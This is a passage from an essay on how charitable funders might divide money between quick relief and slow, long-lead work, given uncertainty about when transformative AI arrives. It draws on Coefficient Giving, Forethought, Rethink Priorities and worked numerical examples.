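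Much of the money will pay for work that helps people soon. Recent grants include $6.1 million to send vaccination teams to communities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and $6.3 million to give infants in Burkina Faso an antibiotic that reduced child deaths by about 14% in a large trial. But Coefficient Giving chose GiveWell partly because delivering health programmes directly is easier to expand than advocacy or scientific research, a reason that would apply even without AI.

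The new money may never arrive. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), the expected funding is the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of some extremely volatile assets, the share of them that donors will soon give away, and the share of those gifts that will go to health and wellbeing. If each were half as large as expected, the total would be an eighth of the expected amount. Coefficient Giving thinks the funding is as likely to far exceed its expectations as to be low or zero, and would rather act now and correct course later.

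This uncertainty gives funders more reason to save some money than the average forecast alone would. Suppose they spend $2 billion this year and are equally likely to spend $4 billion or $1 billion next year. If next year's spending were certain to be the average, $2.5 billion, a dollar saved for then would do 20% less good than a dollar spent now. But the saved dollar does half as much good if spending is $4 billion and twice as much if it is $1 billion, for an average of 25% more. The low case is realistic because spending falls after a one-off surge if nobody replaces the money.

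Coefficient Giving doesn't name the volatile assets. If they include shares in AI companies, its reasons for spending now are likely to be right or wrong together. Rapid progress in AI would then make future donors rich and might reduce the need for their help. If AI disappointed investors, those donors would have less to give, and poor countries would still need as much aid.

### Saving for the transition instead

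Short timelines can also support the opposite advice. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for keeping most philanthropic money until AI is rapidly improving itself. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that AI workers would let charities expand without having to find staff. They also consider reasons against waiting, including that new donors may crowd out old ones and that people's values may drift while they save. The case is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that philanthropy may depend on learning from real-world experience, which more AI labour could not speed up.

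Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports MacAskill's draft estimate that a large donor might give 5% of their budget before the end of 2029, and proposes 30% to 50% instead. It argues, much as Coefficient Giving does, that many future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies, so if AI investments soar, total giving will grow even faster than any one donor's savings.

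The disagreement depends largely on what money can do after AI arrives. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models a donor who pays for safety research beforehand and can use any leftover money afterwards. Even if the median arrival date is ten years away, the donor spends at most about 5% a year. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the donor spent a much larger share each decade.

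Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes that his money will not matter after the transition. He would like to give equal amounts every year until then, which means 20% a year if AI is five years away and 10% if it is ten years away. If both are equally likely, he divides the money in half and follows one plan with each half, giving 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. With a full probability distribution and a median of seven years, he gives about 20% in the first year and less each year after.

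Money saved to help the global poor would have little use after extinction or in a world of shared abundance, but it could be very valuable if abundance reaches few people. In Cook and Wagner's discussion, Caleb Maresca imagines a future in which billions of people have no work or savings while owners of capital earn high returns. Wagner replies that this future is quite specific and a poor basis for saving everything. A donor who gives this future a 10% chance has a reason to save some money, though savings can't help anyone who dies before the donor spends them.

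Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* recommends giving at least 2–8% over the whole period before transformative AI, with more of it later, and giving more now if AI seems unlikely within a decade. In Cook's model, by contrast, a distant arrival is a reason to shift away from quick relief. A funder should therefore decide what money will be worth after transformative AI arrives before changing the budget in response to a forecast.

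### Where effort counts most

Planning for a less likely arrival date can be better, because the same effort may achieve more if AI arrives then. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes this point about efforts to make AI go well. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

People often argue that work to prevent an AI takeover counts most if AI comes soon, since fewer others will have prepared and the risk is higher. But a later date gives people time to raise money, train colleagues and understand the problem better. The value of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. Two researchers separately estimated how good that future would be, and both gave their highest estimates for AI arriving in 2035, at 29% and 54% above their estimates for 2027. On those figures,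 reducing takeover risk by one percentage point if AI came in 2035 would do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI came in 2027.

Forethought thinks experienced people who can start at once may be able to do useful work at short notice, but that money is harder to use well that quickly. It suggests that funders who want to prevent a takeover plan for transformative AI arriving closer to 2035, and tentatively suggests dates such as 2045 for people who want to improve the future in other ways. These dates rest on rough guesses, and the researchers say they might have favored a different date if they had guessed on another day.

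The same method works for health. In the opening example, a funder who sees only a 40% chance of late arrival should still give slow work 55% of the money, because it does so much more good if AI comes late. By contrast, a network of trial sites for AI-discovered drugs is worth more if AI comes early, as long as the network is ready. Forethought also warns that funders can't always postpone work that suits long timelines without losing something. Its examples include outreach to school and university students, which takes years to produce results.

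### What a 40% discount stands for

In May, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among global health, animal welfare and work against global catastrophes. At launch, the fund's model reduced the estimated cost-effectiveness of everything except work on AI risk by 40%. This figure is not a probability that transformative AI will arrive by some date.

The launch announcement ties the 40% discount to the chance of a near-term AI catastrophe. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities said in the comments that it is also meant to cover AI reducing or eliminating the effect of other work, so it combines the loss and redundancy versions of the argument. Davis chose the figure by informally asking several people, including some at AI companies, and adding his own judgement. He said it did not come from a rigorous model and that he would like to improve it.

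Applying the same cut to every programme outside AI ignores when their benefits arrive. With a 4% discount rate and a 2.7% annual hazard of AI arrival, a lasting benefit that starts now and ends when AI arrives loses 40% of its value. A lasting benefit that starts in twenty years loses 65%, while a meal served this month loses almost nothing. A uniform 40% cut also can't help a donor choose between bed nets and laboratory research, because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

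Davis reported that raising the cut to 90% barely changes the share for animal welfare and moves little money to AI. Total funding for preventing catastrophes falls, because the cut also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear war. Diminishing returns alone wouldn't keep the shares this stable. If two causes with logarithmic returns would otherwise get equal shares, a 40% cut to one leaves it with 38% of the money, and a 90% cut leaves it with 9%. Davis also pointed to attitudes to risk, which matter because the model combines several moral outlooks. Someone who dislikes long shots may refuse to fund AI safety even when the alternatives look worse.

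Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now describes a multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI would make the fund's work more effective, and treats extinction separately. This is clearly better than a single cut because it allows ℓ to be large in one programme and negative in another.

### The two mistakes

A funder who discounts too heavily will neglect slow work and regret it if AI comes late, while one who discounts too little will fund slow work and regret it if AI comes early. With constant returns, the first mistake loses 2 units of good per dollar in the opening example (3 minus 1), and the second loses 1.

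The next table assumes logarithmic returns and shows what share of the budget the funder effectively wasted, judged in hindsight. A loss of 25% means that three-quarters of the money, perfectly divided, would have done as much good.

| Share given to slow work | Loss if AI comes late | Loss if AI comes early |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 75% |
| 64% | 3% | 64% |
| 38% | 25% | 38% |
| 10% | 70% | 10% |

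Some insurance against early arrival costs little, but more insurance can cost much more. Cutting the share of the budget set aside for late arrival from 75% to 64% saves 11 percentage points if AI comes early and costs 3% of the budget if it comes late. Cutting that share from 38% to 10% saves 28 points if AI comes early but costs another 45 if it comes late.

Overestimating the chance of late arrival loses a funder about as much as underestimating it. The expected loss is 14% of the budget if the funder believes the chance is 20% when it is really 60%, and also if the funder believes it is 60% when it is really 20%.

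The mistakes differ more in how easily a funder can correct them. If a funder pays for a nursing school that AI then makes redundant, it can't recover the money or use it to relieve the pain of people who have since died, but the nurses' future patients will get good care anyway. If AI comes late and the school closed years ago, patients have no nurse. The funder can reopen the school, but filling the gap will take years, as it does after a break in training scientists.

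Over-discounting therefore does the most harm to work that has a long lead time and depends on continuity, such as training, long-term health studies and crop breeding. It matters much less for a road, which a government can still build in 2035 if it decides not to in 2027. A funder who expects AI early but isn't sure could keep the nursing school open with a smaller intake and postpone the road.

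### If every funder makes the same bet

One funder's mistake does little harm if others choose differently. Suppose ten equal funders make up a field and nine of them give 64% to slow work. If the tenth gives only 10%, the field's average falls to 59%, and the field's loss if AI comes late rises from 3% to 6%. If all ten give 10%, that loss is 70%.

A small funder should therefore look at how the whole field divides its money before dividing its own. If the right share for slow work is 64% and nine of ten funders have moved entirely to fast work, the tenth should give everything to slow work, even if it shares their forecast. If the other nine have all ignored AI, it should give everything to fast work. Coefficient Giving says that the vast majority of its own work on health, science and economic growth isn't focused on the possibility of transformative AI. This suggests there is still room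 for small funders to pay for preparation.

Funders who read the same few forecasters will tend to be wrong at the same time. Those whose wealth is in the same companies will also run short of money together. Coefficient Giving wants the field to depend less on any single funder, including itself, partly to reduce groupthink. But its surge in funding makes GiveWell's programmes more dependent on it for now, and it is betting that other donors will take over. If they don't, charities that hired staff this year may have to lay them off.

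### Grants that allow a change of mind

A funder can reduce the losses from both mistakes by deciding in stages. Suppose a slow project costs $10 million, of which $2 million pays for the first two years. With constant returns and a 20% chance of late arrival, committing the whole sum to the project produces 6 million expected units of good, while spending it on fast work produces 10 million. But suppose the funder learns during the first two years whether AI will come early, and can then move the other $8 million to fast work. The project now produces 30 million units if AI comes late and 8 million if it comes early, an average of 12.4 million. With this option, the slow project is the better choice whenever the chance of late arrival is above about 9%.

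No review will be that informative, and waiting for one that reveals nothing doesn't help the funder. Short grants also make it harder to recruit people who want secure jobs. It makes sense to schedule the decisions for points when a project can stop without waste, such as between one class of nurses and the next.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for new health and wellbeing funds already divides funding into stages. It offers $200,000 to $10 million for up to two years of planning, then $10 million to $50 million or more for up to three years of work. The second stage is for funds that are ready to operate at scale, but a funder could also use the review before that stage to reconsider what AI has changed.

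Reviews work better if the funder writes down beforehand what evidence would change the plan, as the animal advocates who proposed tripwires suggest. The evidence should bear on the programme being funded. A funder can learn little about a rural clinic from an AI's high score on a mathematics test. But if an AI-discovered malaria drug reached African villages within two years of approval, the funder would have good reason to assume a shorter diffusion lag and spend less on older treatments. Dickens recalculates before each donation, because even another year without transformative AI changes the probabilities.

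The plan should also cover what to do if AI does not arrive early. Suppose a funder counts arrival by 2032 as early and thinks it has a 40% chance. If AI hasn't arrived by then, the funder only has to raise the share for slow work from 64% to 75%. A funder who began at 38% would have to roughly double it, perhaps after some of the best organisations had closed.

A reserve lets the funder redirect money when the evidence changes. The Cross-Cause Fund holds back part of its money because the recommended amount for some recipients could be several times their current budgets, and it bases later payments on the opportunities that come up. A reserve meant to pay for slow work if AI comes late should not consist of AI shares, because they would probably have fallen in value by the time the funder needed the money.

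Some work is useful whenever AI arrives. The vaccination teams in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protect children now, and the same staff and supply routes could later deliver a vaccine AI helped discover. In the units of the opening example, with constant returns, a project that does 1.2 units of good in either case is always better than fast work, and better than slow work if the chance of late arrival is below 40%. But almost any applicant can claim that a project is useful in both cases. A funder can test the claim by asking whether they would pay for the project if they knew AI was coming in 2030, and whether they would if they knew it wasn't coming until 2070.
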